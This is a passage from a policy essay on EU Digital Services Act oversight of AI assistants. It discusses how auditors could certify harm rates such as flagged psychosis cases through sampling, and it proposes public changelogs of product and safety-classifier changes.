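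Audited totals could be published more often. The DSA already requires yearly risk assessments and independent audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes them as long, legalistic and often hard to understand. The audits assess how well platforms protect users, but they don't certify how many people a harm affected.

To certify a figure such as OpenAI's 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, an auditor would have to check random samples of both flagged and unflagged users. The flagged sample would show how many alarms were false. Missed cases are much harder to measure. If clinicians checked 10,000 unflagged users and found no emergencies, the rate among unflagged users could still be as high as 0.03%, nearly half of OpenAI's estimate. Lowering that limit to 0.003% would require checking about 100,000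 users, and each check would mean reading someone's private conversations. An auditor might reasonably certify the false-alarm rate every quarter and look for missed cases once a year.

Logs of product changes would cost much less and reveal almost nothing about individual users. Under the EU rules, companies must document the data they give to approved researchers, including a record of changes, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a page from Croatia's communications regulator, HAKOM. No rule seems to require AI companies to make a similar log public.

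A useful changelog entry would give the date, the countries and the share of users affected. For example, it might record that on 3 March an assistant began offering 10% of US users help with complaints. A regulator that saw complaints jump that week could ask the company whether those users had complained more than the other 90%. Companies often introduce features gradually, so they may already have the comparison. They could leave out details that would help people evade safety systems, such as the exact threshold at which a classifier flags a message, and still publish the date the threshold changed.
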